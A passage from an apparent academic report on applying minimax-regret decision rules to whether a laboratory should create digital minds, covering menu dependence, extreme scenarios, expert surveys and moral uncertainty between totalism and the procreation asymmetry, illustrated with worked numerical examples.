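The laboratory's choice also depends on how much the rival design is worth in its good case. Below 60, the laboratory builds the first design. Between 60 and 130, it builds nothing, and above 130, it builds the rival. Improving the rival can therefore stop the laboratory from building the first design, even when the improvement is too small to make the laboratory build the rival.

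No probabilities would make abstaining the best choice by expected value here. If p is the chance that the first design would flourish, the first design has an expected value of 140p − 40 and the rival 120 − 150p. The first is positive when p is above 2/7 and the second when p is below 4/5, so at least one design always beats abstaining, and the better of the two is worth at least 37 whatever p is. Anderson and Zachary give a similar example with three scenarios, in which no set of probabilities supports the minimax choice. They use it to dispute the idea that minimax rules treat scenarios equally and so must roughly match an equal weighting. With equal weights, the rival is worth 45, the first design 30 and abstaining 0, so the option the laboratory chose ranks last.

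### Independence and property alpha

The independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that adding an option to a menu either leave the choice unchanged or change it to the new option. If a laboratory would build one design rather than nothing, and a second design becomes available, the condition allows it to build either design but not to switch to building nothing.

Property alpha, a condition associated with the economist Amartya Sen, requires that an option acceptable on one menu stay acceptable on any smaller menu that still contains it. Under minimax regret, abstaining is acceptable when the laboratory has all three options. If the engineers withdraw the rival, abstaining should remain acceptable, but minimax regret now requires the laboratory to build the first design.

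A chooser with some information about probabilities can break the condition too. *Choice Structures in Games* (Galeazzi and Marti 2023) gives an example in which a player, Ida, faces an opponent who will move left or right. She believes only that the chance of right is at least 25%. Her four options pay 5 or 0, 3 or 0, 1 or 3, and 1 or 2, where the first number is her payoff if the opponent goes left. The first three are all acceptable because they tie for the lowest maximum expected regret, which is 3. If the option paying 5 or 0 is removed, the best payoff on the left drops from 5 to 3. The maximum expected regret of the option paying 1 or 3 then falls to 1.5, while that of the option paying 3 or 0 stays at 3, so the option paying 3 or 0 is no longer acceptable.

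No single ranking of Ida's options could produce both results. Galeazzi and Marti therefore represent such players with choice functions, which specify the acceptable options for each menu separately.

### Building some of each

The laboratory abstained partly because it had to fill all ten places with one design or leave them all empty. Suppose it can give a share q of the places to the first design and the rest to the rival. The mixture falls short of the best available value by 130(1 − q) if the first design would flourish and by 160q if it would suffer. The larger shortfall is smallest where they are equal:

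130(1 − q) = 160q, which gives q = 13/29

About 45% of the minds then follow the first design and 55% follow the rival. This mixture's largest regret is about 72, compared with 120 for abstaining. The mixture is worth about 28 in one scenario and 48 in the other, so it is better than abstaining in both.

If only whole minds can be created, the lowest possible maximum regret is 76. Creating four minds of the first design and five of the rival achieves this, and one place is left empty only because the numbers must be whole. Filling that place with another rival mind would raise the maximum regret to 78.

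A mixture guarantees that somebody suffers, because either the five rival minds have lives worth −3 each or the four others have lives worth −4 each. A totalist can accept this because the happy lives outweigh the miserable ones. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry counts only the misery, so on this view the mixture is worth −15 or −16 and the laboratory should abstain.

If the laboratory can run only one design, it could choose at random, with a 45% chance of picking the first. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) notes that when the data leave a treatment's effect partly unknown, the minimax-regret rule may involve randomising, and there may be more than one such rule. Randomising lowers the largest expected regret to 72, but that figure applies only before the draw. Once a design has been drawn, the laboratory may still end up with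 a regret of 130 or 160.

### Why regret and independence conflict

Anderson and Zachary prove that almost every other way of using regret, besides taking the maximum, is also menu-dependent. Their result covers any rule that scores options by their regrets, provided that small changes in regret never make the score jump and that a larger regret never improves it. If there are at least three options and the rule satisfies independence, it must make the same choices as maximizing expected value with some set of probabilities.

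When a third option improves in one scenario, it can add the same amount to the other two options' regrets there. Independence requires that this not change how those two are ranked, so only the differences between their regrets can matter. Regret profiles with equal scores therefore lie on flat, parallel surfaces, like the lines on a graph where 2x + 3y is constant. This means the rule adds up the regrets with fixed weights. None of the weights is negative, because more regret never improves the score, and if they are scaled to sum to one, they work as probabilities.

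Minimizing expected regret ranks options the same way as maximizing expected value. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) describes this result as well known. An option's expected regret is the expected value of always knowing the best option, minus the option's own expected value. The first term is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

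In the ten-minds example without the rival, the first design has regrets of 0 and 40 in the two scenarios, and abstaining has regrets of 100 and 0. With equal weights, their scores are 20 and 50. Adding the rival raises each option's regret in the second scenario by 120, so the scores become 80 and 110, and the gap is still 30. But the maximum regret rises from 40 to 160 for the first design and from 100 to 120 for abstaining, so abstaining now has the lower maximum of the two.

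A chooser who wants to avoid both probabilities and menu dependence therefore has to give up minimax regret. Maximin avoids both, but it rules out creating digital minds as long as suffering is possible.

Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats violations of independence as a way to identify ambiguity from behaviour. On this approach, someone whose choices shift with the menu has no single probability distribution. This makes menu dependence look less like a mistake, though maximin choosers also lack a single distribution and their choices don't depend on the menu.

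Even rough probabilities can remove the problem in the rival example. Halpern and Leung describe a rule that takes a set of probability distributions and selects the option whose largest expected regret across the set is smallest. If the laboratory believes only that p is between 10% and 90%, the largest expected regrets are 118 for abstaining, 144 for the first design and 117 for the rival, so the rule narrowly favors building the rival. The rule selects abstaining only if the laboratory considers possible both values of p below 2/7 and values above roughly 90%.

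Halpern and Leung's own proposal also weights each distribution by how well it predicts the evidence compared with the best predictor in the set. Suppose the laboratory gets a test result that is twice as likely if the first design would flourish as if it would suffer. The flourishing scenario keeps a weight of 1 and the suffering scenario gets one half. The largest weighted regrets are then 100 for abstaining, 80 for the first design and 130 for the rival, so the laboratory builds the first design. With enough evidence from a stable source, the rule approaches ordinary maximizing of expected value, and menu dependence fades. Such evidence may not be obtainable for digital minds, although McClelland's view that valence is the tractable part of the problem gives some reason for hope.

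### Choices that go round in a circle

Anderson and Zachary also show that pairwise choices under minimax regret can form a cycle. The following invented figures about digital minds produce such a cycle.

| Design | Value in scenario 1 | Value in scenario 2 | Value in scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 30 |

In a choice between A and B, B could fall short of A by 30, while A could fall short of B by no more than 20, so the laboratory picks A. For the same reason, it picks B over C, and C over A. With all three available, each has a largest regret of 30, so they tie.

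If the laboratory compares two designs and then compares the winner with the third, the design introduced last always wins. Whoever sets the order of comparison can therefore choose the design.

A laboratory with these preferences is also open to a money pump. It would pay a little to replace B with A, then A with C, and then C with B. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with arguments of this kind. The usual reply is that if a laboratory knows it will be offered all three designs, it should compare them together from the start, and would then have no reason to pay for any swap. This reply works when the laboratory knows the designs in advance, but it doesn't help one that is offered A this year without knowing that anybody will invent C.

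### Steering the choice with designs nobody will build

An advocate can exploit menu dependence. Anderson and Zachary prove that if one option is better than all the others in at least one scenario, adding a suitable further option can make it the minimax-regret choice. The added option has to be so much better in that scenario that every older option has its largest regret there, and so bad in the others that it doesn't win itself. The favoured option then has the smallest maximum regret, because it falls short by the least in that scenario.

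To make the laboratory abstain, an opponent of digital minds needs to list a design that is worth more than 60 in the case where the ordinary minds would suffer, but bad enough in the other cases that the laboratory won't build it. (The formula in Anderson and Zachary's proof would give a design worth only 40, which is too little here, but the result holds with a larger figure.) An impossible ideal changed the choice at the same value of 60 when it served as the baseline, and it can do so again as a menu option if nobody checks whether the listed designs would work.

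An unchosen design can change the choice even when the laboratory can combine designs. With only the first design available, the laboratory creates seven minds. If a supporter adds a speculative design worth +20 per mind if the first design would flourish and −300 per mind if it would suffer, the laboratory creates all ten minds from the first design and none from the speculative one. If an opponent instead adds a design with those two values swapped, the laboratory creates no minds.

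Both advocates can be honest about the bad case, since they only have to persuade people that the good case is possible. That claim is hard to refute when nobody understands what makes a digital mind happy.

Anderson and Zachary are concerned about firms that compete for public money. Britain's National Grid has used minimax-regret analysis in deciding each year which reinforcements to the electricity network should start. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, a planner can choose any combination of three projects, X, Y and Z. Minimax regret selects only Y when all three are available, but both X and Y when Z is not. A firm that wanted to block X could therefore propose Z with no prospect of building it.

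Anderson and Zachary suggest a possible remedy, which is to measure regret from the median option, because extreme values have less influence on a median. Under this rule, their method for making a favoured option win no longer works in general. But on a short menu, median regret can be easier to manipulate. Suppose someone adds a pointless option worth −1 where the first design would flourish and +1 where it would suffer. The median of the three values is then 0 in both scenarios, so abstaining has no loss, the first design has a largest loss of 40, and the laboratory abstains. Under ordinary minimax regret, the same addition makes almost no difference, and the laboratory still creates the minds.

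Splitting or combining decisions can also change the result. Anderson and Zachary describe two identical projects, each of which minimax regret would approve on its own, but a planner who considers them together approves only one. The same can happen with two laboratories whose minds would all flourish or all suffer. If suffering counts double, the bad case at each laboratory is −80. Each laboratory deciding alone would create its ten minds, because its largest regret is 80 if it does and 100 if it doesn't. A regulator deciding for both finds a largest regret of 200 if neither goes ahead, 160 if both do and 100 if just one does, so it allows only one. People could therefore try to change how many minds get built by arguing over who should decide.

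### Which additions can matter

An advocate can't always change the choice by adding an option. Anderson and Zachary report that Stoye gives eight axioms that together imply minimax regret, and two of them keep part of the independence condition. In the cases these two cover, a new option can change the choice only by being chosen itself. One covers choices without uncertainty, where no option's result depends on the scenario. The other covers cases where, in each scenario, some existing option is at least as good as the new one.

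For a laboratory with only the first design, this excludes any addition worth at most 100 in the flourishing scenario and at most 0 in the suffering one. For example, adding a design worth +90 in the flourishing scenario and −200 in the suffering one would not change the choice. Adding one worth +90 and −5 would, but only because the laboratory would build the added design.

A defender can argue that the remaining cases don't involve irrelevant alternatives. If the first design would suffer, a laboratory that ignored the rival really has missed 120, and a measure of the loss from ignorance should include it. That is a good reason for the regrets to go up, but a weaker one for abstaining to overtake the first design, because the missed 120 is the same for both. Their order changes because the rule considers only each option's largest regret.

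### When a menu carries information

Violating independence is sometimes reasonable. In a well-known example from Sen, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would go home if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine, because the extra option is evidence about the acquaintance.

*Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?*, a forum post, describes two bets. One pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2, and the other pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1. Most people would take the safe £10. But if the wording of a third bet revealed that the number is 71 × 83 × 173, they should switch to the £30 bet.

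A laboratory might learn from its menu in a similar way. Engineers who can describe a design that would flourish in exactly the cases where the first would suffer must have some idea of what the uncertainty is about, and they may be able to test it. If a company's menu included training its systems to deny that they feel anything, that would be some reason to trust the company's welfare reports less.

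Such information would appear in the table as new values or as a scenario the laboratory could rule out. In the rival example, the first design is worth +100 or −40 and abstaining is worth 0, both before and after the rival appears. The laboratory has learned nothing about either option, so Sen's case doesn't justify the change from creating to abstaining.

### Redescribing the options

Another defence is that abstaining when the rival exists might be a different act from abstaining when it doesn't, just as taking the last biscuit is different from taking one of many. If so, property alpha doesn't apply, because the act of abstaining on the large menu isn't an option on the small one.

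This defence can rescue any pattern of choice because, as Sen pointed out, conditions that compare menus need the same option to appear on more than one of them. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, criticises using it to protect requirements of rationality from counterexamples. People even use it to protect transitivity, the requirement that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

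A sensible restriction is to treat two options as different only if they differ in something that matters. What matters depends on the chooser's moral view. For a totalist, only the welfare in the outcome matters, and abstaining produces the same welfare whether or not an engineer has designed a rival. Treating a missed better design as bad in itself would count the missed welfare twice, because regret already includes it. Someone who cares about fairness has a stronger case for treating the same outcome as a different option when the alternatives change, because an unequal outcome may be unjust only when people could have avoided the inequality.

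### Menu dependence in population ethics

Moral philosophers have separate reasons for letting choices depend on the menu. Stewart's *Path Independence and a Persistent Paradox of Population Ethics* discusses a couple who can have no child or a child with a mild disability. Both choices may be permissible. But if the couple could also have the same child without the disability, having the child with the disability no longer seems permissible, although having no child still does.

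Stewart thinks a theory can allow this and still satisfy path independence. Under this condition, a chooser can split a menu into parts, shortlist the acceptable options from each, and choose from the shortlist without changing the result. Path independence is equivalent to property alpha combined with Aizerman's axiom. Under that axiom, removing only unacceptable options from a menu cannot make any of the remaining unacceptable options acceptable.

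The couple's choices satisfy both, while the laboratory's satisfy neither. The laboratory accepts only abstaining when all three options are on the menu, and only the first design when the choice is between that design and abstaining. If it compared its options two at a time, in any order, it would end up with the rival, but if it compared all three at once, it would abstain.

Path independence is still strong enough to cause trouble. Stewart uses it to prove a version of Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox. Take three populations:

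- A is a population of people with blissful lives.
- A+ contains the same people and a huge number of others whose lives are barely worth living.
- E has as many people as A+ and a slightly higher total welfare, shared equally, so every life in E is barely worth living.

Many people think it permissible to choose A+ over A, since A+ only adds lives worth living. They think it wrong to choose A+ over E, which is more equal and has more welfare, and wrong to choose E over A. Now suppose all three are available. By property alpha, any option acceptable among the three must also be acceptable in each pair that contains it. This rules out E, which they reject when the alternative is A, and A+, which they reject when the alternative is E. Only A is left, so Aizerman's axiom makes A the only acceptable choice between A and A+, which contradicts the first judgment.

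The philosopher Johann Frick accepts all three judgments and holds that only A is permissible on the full menu. In his view, the availability of E makes the inequality in A+ unjust, so A+ is wrong even though E is wrong too. This violates Aizerman's axiom but not property alpha. Meacham's Harm Minimizing View has the same structure in the case of the three happy minds, where the availability of each of two ways of creating them makes the other impermissible.

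Stewart suggests that Frick could replace Aizerman's axiom with a weaker one, weak gamma. If an option is the only acceptable one on one menu and is acceptable on another, it must be acceptable when the two menus are combined. Minimax regret violates this too. The rival is the only acceptable option when the alternative is abstaining and when the alternative is the first design, but it isn't acceptable when all three are on the menu.

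| Condition | The couple's choice | Frick's view of A, A+ and E | Minimax regret with the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property alpha | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |
| Aizerman's axiom | Satisfied | Violated | Violated |
| Weak gamma | Satisfied | Satisfied | Violated |

Weak gamma has a drawback too. Stewart notes that a theory with property alpha and weak gamma can allow rankings that are not transitive, and many philosophers would rather give up one of the three judgments about populations than transitivity.

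Frick's example therefore gives a defender of minimax regret little support. In his case and the couple's, adding an option creates an objection to another option, and removing the added option removes the objection. In the rival's case, removing an option the laboratory was never going to choose makes its actual choice wrong, even though the removal changes nothing about abstaining that a totalist would care about.

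Minimax regret does better on another of Stewart's tests. A theory that may use a separate ranking for every menu can fit any choices, because one can always rank what someone chose above what they didn't. Stewart therefore asks for principles that connect the rankings. Minimax regret has one, since the menu affects the ranking only through the best value in each scenario. A stricter principle would require that if one option ranks at least as high as another on a large menu, it also does so on every smaller menu containing both. Minimax regret can't meet this principle, because the principle implies property alpha, which minimax regret violates.

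### Policy rules and moral theories

Menu dependence causes different problems for a policy rule than for a moral theory. Somebody has to write the list of options that a policy rule compares, and people with a stake in the result may help write it. If firms or campaigners can change the decision by adding speculative designs, planners who hoped to avoid arguments over probabilities will face them again when deciding what belongs on the list.

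This objection has less force against a moral theory. What a laboratory ought to do depends on the options it really has, and nobody can change those by submitting a proposal. But a moral theory still needs a reason for its menu dependence. Person-affecting views can give one, because what a person could have had may affect whether they have a complaint. It is hard to see what reason a totalist could give for abstaining from both designs when one has a positive expected value under every possible probability.

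But the menu dependence comes only from minimax regret, the rule for uncertainty, and not from totalism. A totalist can therefore avoid it by dropping minimax regret without giving up totalism, whereas Frick and Meacham would have to change their views of what is right.

Menu dependence is easier to limit in policy. A regulator can let the laboratory build some of each design, which removes the case for abstaining in the rival example. It can also work out the choice with and without each doubtful design, and treat the result as unsettled if it changes. By Stoye's second axiom, the regulator needs to check only designs that would be the best available in some scenario, because only those can affect the choice between the others. For the rival, it would want evidence that ten such minds could be worth more than 60 where the first design would suffer. Without that evidence, it can leave the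 rival off the menu, and the laboratory then chooses between building the first design and building nothing.

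## Which scenarios and moral views enter the comparison

Anyone who uses minimax regret has to list scenarios as well as options. The example of the ten minds has used two scenarios so far, one in which they flourish and one in which they suffer. People with a stake in the result can argue over which scenarios to list, as well as which options, because the rule doesn't take into account how likely a listed scenario is.

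### How one extreme scenario settles the choice

Suppose a critic suggests that training might leave the minds in constant torment, so that creating them would be worth −1,000. The largest regret of creating them would then be 1,000, while the largest regret of abstaining would still be 100, so the laboratory would abstain. If a supporter instead suggested that the minds might live in bliss worth +1,000, the largest regret would be 1,000 for abstaining and still 40 for creating. The laboratory would create the minds, as before, but the gap between the two regrets would be much wider.

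| Scenarios on the list | Largest regret of creating | Largest regret of abstaining | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing and suffering | 40 | 100 | Create |
| The same, plus torment | 1,000 | 100 | Abstain |
| The same, plus bliss | 40 | 1,000 | Create |
| The same, plus torment and bliss | 1,000 | 1,000 | Tie |

The torment scenario reverses the choice even if its probability is one in a billion, and any value below −100 would have reversed it too. Anderson and Zachary describe a similar effect in a chooser who does use probabilities but becomes more and more averse to high costs. In the limit, the scenario with the highest cost outweighs all the others as long as its probability is above zero.

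Creating only some of the minds helps less once torment is included as a scenario. The share that minimizes the largest regret falls from 5/7 to 1/11, which is less than one mind in ten. If only whole minds can be created, creating one gives the same largest regret as creating none, which is 100.

Adding moderate scenarios doesn't reduce the influence of the extreme ones. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, studies choices of a single quantity, such as how much electricity capacity Great Britain should buy. He assumes that costs are convex, meaning that each further unit adds at least as much cost as the one before. He proves that two scenarios then determine the result, and the others can matter only if they become more extreme. The share of minds to create is a choice of this type. The laboratory could add a thousand scenarios worth between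 −40 and +100, and the share would still be 5/7.

According to Anderson and Zachary, at most n + 1 scenarios affect a choice of n quantities. If the laboratory were deciding how many minds of each of three designs to create, at most four scenarios would determine its decision, however many it listed. Planners who reject probabilities as arbitrary may therefore rely on what Anderson and Zachary call "a similarly arbitrary choice of a very small number of specific scenarios".

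### Gains without an upper limit

Regret compares an option with the best value available, so the value of the available options must have an upper limit. Halpern and Leung assume such a limit in every scenario. Suppose instead that a laboratory could create as many happy minds as it liked, each worth +10. Whatever number it chose, it could have created any larger number, so every choice would have infinite regret and regret could not rank them.

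An endless list of scenarios is also a problem, even if each scenario has a best value. Nobody knows how intense a digital mind's happiness could be, so creating the ten minds might be worth 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on. Abstaining then has no largest regret. If the worst case for creating the minds is still −40, a laboratory following the rule creates them. If suffering has no limit either, creating them also has no largest regret, and the rule gives no answer.

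Physics probably limits how many digital minds could exist, and even Bostrom's figure of 10³⁸ simulated people is finite. A finite limit makes regret well defined. The choice then depends on whether the best possible case is further from zero than the worst, and nobody has measured either.

### Reasons to leave a scenario out

Leaving out torment because it is too far-fetched requires a judgment about probability, which people who use minimax regret hoped to avoid. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends maximin for some environmental decisions, makes the same kind of judgment when he counts only realistic threats. A probability cut-off is also crude. If the laboratory ignores any scenario with less than a 1% chance, raising its estimate for torment from 0.9% to 1.1% takes that scenario from having no influence to determining the choice.

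Gardiner's principle comes from John Rawls, who thought maximin reasonable under three conditions: the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options hardly acceptable. Someone who accepts the procreation asymmetry could say that the choice to create the ten minds meets all three, as long as existing people would gain little from them. A totalist would deny that it meets the second, because a totalist cares about the possible gain of 100. People who disagree about possible happiness therefore can't use Rawls's conditions to settle whether to concentrate on the worst case.

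A more useful test applies the same standard to good and bad scenarios. Designers of digital minds would be free of the biological limits on how intense feelings can be, which is an equally good reason to take torment and bliss seriously. A laboratory that lists −1,000 for this reason should therefore also list +1,000, and its options then tie. To list only torment, a critic needs evidence specific to suffering, such as signs that a training method works mainly by punishment.

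Possibilities that the laboratory controls don't belong on the list of scenarios. Neglecting the minds' welfare and designing them with care, for example, are both options. Anderson and Zachary assume that decisions don't affect the scenarios, but they warn planners that a decision can make the outcomes that favour it more likely. For instance, a laboratory that decides to create digital minds may then pay for research into making them happy.

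### What experts expect

Caviola and Saad provide some evidence about which scenarios are plausible. Their 67 participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad asked for reasons as well as numbers, and emphasized the reasons because the questions were so speculative.

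In one question, participants rated how good or bad the total welfare of all digital minds would be ten years after the first one, assuming that the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The scale ran from 1 (strongly negative) to 7 (strongly positive), with 4 as roughly neutral. Among the 52 who answered, the median was 5 and the mean was 4.4, and 20% expected a negative total.

Participants' reasons for optimism were that designers could build minds to be happy, that happier systems might work or sell better, and that digital minds might be able to change themselves to avoid bad experiences. Their reasons for pessimism included painful training, monotonous work, and users who don't believe that their systems can feel anything.

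These answers support keeping both flourishing and suffering on the list. They are less useful for setting probabilities, because the 20% is a share of participants, not the chance that a given mind will suffer. A positive total could also include many miserable minds. The bigger problem for minimax regret is that "strongly negative" has no number attached, so the answers can't show whether a case worth −1,000 is plausible. Most participants doubted that super-beneficiaries, here meaning minds with over a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare, would account for much of the total within ten years. But torment worth −1,000 is only 25 times worse than the ordinary bad case, so their doubts don't rule it out.

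The sample may also lean towards people who take digital minds seriously, because Caviola and Saad recruited through digital-minds research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and professional contacts. They can compare their timing estimates with a larger survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 70% chance of AI systems with subjective experience by 2100. Their own participants put the chance of digital minds by then at 65%. The similarity is reassuring, but the comparison doesn't cover the welfare estimates.

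### How many minds there might be

In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) estimates how many AI systems will have five traits that make them natural candidates for moral concern: stable goals, a coherent personality, the ability to act in complex environments, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. A system could have all five and feel nothing, so many of the systems Shiller counts might not be digital minds in this report's sense.

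Shiller estimates demand by going through possible uses, such as virtual friends and replacement workers, and supply by projecting the computing power of AI chips. By these estimates, there could be hundreds of millions of these systems by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, but a 95% confidence interval would span several orders of magnitude. Shiller thinks the number will probably be limited more by how comfortable people feel with person-like machines than by computing power.

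Extreme scenarios strongly influence these estimates too. In the median projection, most of the systems are consumer products such as companions, personal assistants and game characters, but the expected number depends more on unlikely futures with huge numbers of simulated people or artificial office workers. An expected value at least weights these futures by their low probability, which minimax regret would not do.

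The number of digital minds of each kind could change a decision about whether to allow a whole industry. Shiller expects the number of systems in social roles to depend on the number of humans, while other uses may have no such limit. Suppose the good scenario contains a billion companions with lives worth +10 each, and the bad one contains a hundred billion simulated people with lives worth −4 each. Allowing the industry would then be worth +10 billion or −400 billion, so minimax regret would favour a ban. If instead the simulated people had lives worth +10 and the companions had lives worth −4, the totals would be +1,000 billion and −4 billion, and the rule would favour allowing the industry. Shiller's estimates don't cover welfare, so they don't show which case is closer to the truth.

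### Using a range of probabilities

A laboratory that can't give a single probability of flourishing may still be able to give a range. It can then choose the option whose largest expected regret across that range is smallest. This rule is called minimax expected regret, and it is the one that narrowly favoured building the rival design.

Suppose the probability p that the ten minds would flourish is between 10% and 30%. Abstaining has an expected regret of 100p, which is at most 30. Creating has an expected regret of 40(1 − p), which is at most 36. The laboratory therefore abstains, although it would create the minds if it put no limits on p.

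If the range runs from a to b, the laboratory creates the minds when

100b > 40(1 − a)

A range from 0 to 1 gives ordinary minimax regret. If the ends of the range, a and b, are equal, the rule matches maximizing expected value, and the threshold is 2/7. When a is 10%, the laboratory starts creating digital minds once b is above 36%. Because the choice depends on a and b, people who want a particular result can now argue about those values.

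The rule handles far-fetched scenarios more gradually than a cut-off does. Suppose the chance of flourishing is between 40% and 80%, and the chance of torment worth −1,000 is at most t. The largest expected regret is 80 for abstaining and 40(0.6 − t) + 1,000t, or 24 + 960t, for creating. The laboratory therefore creates the minds if t is below about 5.8%. Raising t from 0.9% to 1.1% adds about 2 to the largest expected regret of creating and doesn't change the choice.

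Some planners may find it easier to compare how likely scenarios are than to give percentages. Anderson and Zachary describe a version in which the planner chooses a few core scenarios and requires each extreme variant to be less likely than its core scenario. This requirement is not enough to favor creating the ten minds. If torment only has to be less likely than ordinary suffering, both could still have probabilities close to one half, and the expected regret of creating would be close to 520. The laboratory would create the minds only if it could say that ordinary suffering was more than 15 times as likely as torment.

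### Weighting the probabilities

Halpern and Leung object that a plain set of probabilities draws a sharp line between the probabilities it includes and those it leaves out, and that a chooser who uses one may be unable to learn. To illustrate the second problem, they imagine a robot that falls downstairs while carrying 1,000 cupcakes. A short fall would have broken one cupcake and a long fall ten. The robot then hears that the first 100 cupcakes are intact, which is evidence of a short fall. But if it updates each hypothesis separately, the long-fall hypothesis still implies ten broken cupcakes, and the robot has no way to record that this hypothesis has become less credible.

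Weighting each distribution by how well it predicted the evidence, compared with the best predictor in the set, solves this. In the example, the weight of the long fall drops from 1 to about 0.39. The chooser then calculates

largest weighted expected regret of option f = max over distributions P of (weight of P) × (expected regret of f under P)

and takes the option for which this is smallest.

Suppose the ten minds have a 10% chance of flourishing under a pessimistic theory of valence and a 30% chance under an optimistic one. With equal weights, the laboratory abstains, because the largest expected regret is 30 for abstaining and 36 for creating the minds. Researchers then test both theories on people and get a result that had a probability of 60% under the pessimistic theory and 90% under the optimistic one, so the pessimistic theory's weight falls from 1 to 2/3. The weighted regret of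 creating the minds is now 24 under the pessimistic theory and 28 under the optimistic one, while the weighted regret of abstaining is about 7 and 30. The laboratory now creates the minds, because 28 is less than 30. Without weights, it would still abstain, however many such results favoured the optimistic theory.

Halpern and Leung recommend this method only if the process that produces the evidence stays the same. It would not suit somebody tossing a coin whose bias changes with each toss. AI test results may have this problem because developers often change how they build and train the systems.

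### Moral views as scenarios

A laboratory that is also unsure which moral view is right could list every combination of a moral view and a fate for the minds. The table below does this for totalism and the procreation asymmetry, assuming that a unit of misery counts the same on both views.

| Regret | Totalism, minds flourish | Totalism, minds suffer | Asymmetry, minds flourish | Asymmetry, minds suffer | Largest regret |
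|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create ten minds | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Abstain | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The laboratory creates the minds, just as it would if the asymmetry were not on the list. It does so whether its credence in totalism (its degree of belief that totalism is true) is 99% or 0.001%. Anyone who finds the asymmetry far more plausible than totalism but isn't certain of it would have to act as a totalist here.

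In the same way, a more extreme view could replace totalism in determining the choice. If the list included a view on which suffering counts ten times as much, creating would have a largest regret of 400 and the laboratory would abstain. Views on which less is at stake do not affect the choice. For example, Caviola and Saad report encountering the unusual view in their survey that positive welfare does not exist. Adding this view would change nothing, because its figures for the ten minds are the same as the asymmetry's.

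Minimax regret avoids a problem with acting on the view one finds most credible. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, object that this approach depends on how one counts views. Suppose the laboratory gives totalism a credence of 40% and the asymmetry 60%, and so acts on the asymmetry. If it instead counts two versions of the asymmetry as separate views, with a credence of 30% each, it acts on totalism. Splitting a view in two makes no difference to minimax regret.

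### Whether two moral views can share a scale

The table compares 100 units of value on totalism with 40 on the asymmetry, which requires a common scale. Greaves and Ord show why such a scale is a problem. In their example, population A has 4 people with an average welfare of 50, and population B has 16 people with an average of 25. On totalism, B is better by 200 units. On the average view, where a population's value is its average welfare, A is better by 25. Someone with equal credence in both views might conclude that B is better. But multiplying all the average view's values by a million would reverse that conclusion without changing how the view ranks populations. Several philosophers, including John Broome, have concluded that nobody can compare values across moral theories.

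Suppose one unit of value on the asymmetry is worth k units on totalism, where k is at least 1. The largest regret is then 40k for creating the ten minds and 100 for abstaining, so the laboratory abstains if k is above 2.5.

One way to choose k is to find cases where the two views agree. The misery of the ten minds is a loss of 40 under both totalism and the asymmetry, which suggests setting k at 1, as in the table. Greaves and Ord call this approach content-based.

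Range normalisation instead gives each view equal weight by making the distance between its best and worst outcomes the same. Values run from −40 to 100 under totalism, a range of 140, and from −40 to 0 under the asymmetry, a range of 40. After dividing by these ranges, the largest regret is 100/140, or about 0.71, for abstaining and 40/40, or 1, for creating, so the laboratory now abstains. This is equivalent to setting k at 3.5. If the laboratory can choose how many minds to create, it creates four instead of seven.

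Giving the two views an equal say makes the same misery count 3.5 times as much on the asymmetry as on totalism, even though the views agree about how bad it is. This happens only because the asymmetry counts less in the other scenario as good.

Range normalisation also makes the choice depend on the menu in a new way. Suppose the laboratory could also build the minds carelessly, for a value of +50 if they flourish and −100 if they suffer. Building them properly is better in both scenarios, so adding the careless option makes no difference under ordinary minimax regret. But it widens the ranges to 200 for totalism and 100 for the asymmetry. The largest regrets become 0.5 for abstaining and 0.4 for building the minds properly, so the choice switches back to creating them. The laboratory could avoid this by normalising over the range of all possible options, but Greaves and Ord note that such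 a set is hard to define. If a view's values have no limit, which may be true of totalism, there is also no range to divide by.

A third approach treats the scale as part of the moral view, so many versions of totalism would rank outcomes identically but differ in how much is at stake. Greaves and Ord mention "hysterical" versions of a theory, on which everything matters a million times more, and suggest giving them very low credence. But low credence has no effect under minimax regret. If the laboratory listed ever more hysterical versions of both views, neither option would have a largest regret.

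MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that people can reasonably use different scales to compare the stakes of moral theories, so moral uncertainty alone doesn't lead straight to practical conclusions. A laboratory could divide its credence among several scales. MacAskill finds it somewhat plausible that the scale with the higher stakes would then mostly determine the choice, but he worries about fanaticism if the credence in that scale is very small. Under minimax regret, that scale would determine the choice regardless of its credence.

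### Weighing moral views by credence

Greaves and Ord mainly discuss expected moral value, which multiplies an option's value on each view by the credence in that view and adds the results. They show that as the number of lives at stake grows, this approach increasingly favours what totalism recommends, even for someone who thinks totalism is probably false.

For example, suppose a laboratory can create N happy minds, each with a welfare of 10, but doing so would leave existing people worse off by 30 in total. The laboratory gives totalism a credence of 1% and gives the rest to the view that only people who exist either way count. The expected moral value of creating the minds is 0.01 × 10N − 30, which is positive when N is above 300.

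In their own example, Greaves and Ord suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion new people per century. Present people could reduce the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare. On totalism, the case for this sacrifice is 99 times as strong as the case against it on a person-affecting view. Totalism therefore determines the choice if credence in it is more than about 1% of credence in the person-affecting view.

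Strictly, a critical-level view prevails. A credence of 40% in totalism and 10% in a view with a critical level of c has the same effect as a credence of 50% in a view with a critical level of c/5. If the added lives would be mediocre, this can change the result to favor not creating them.

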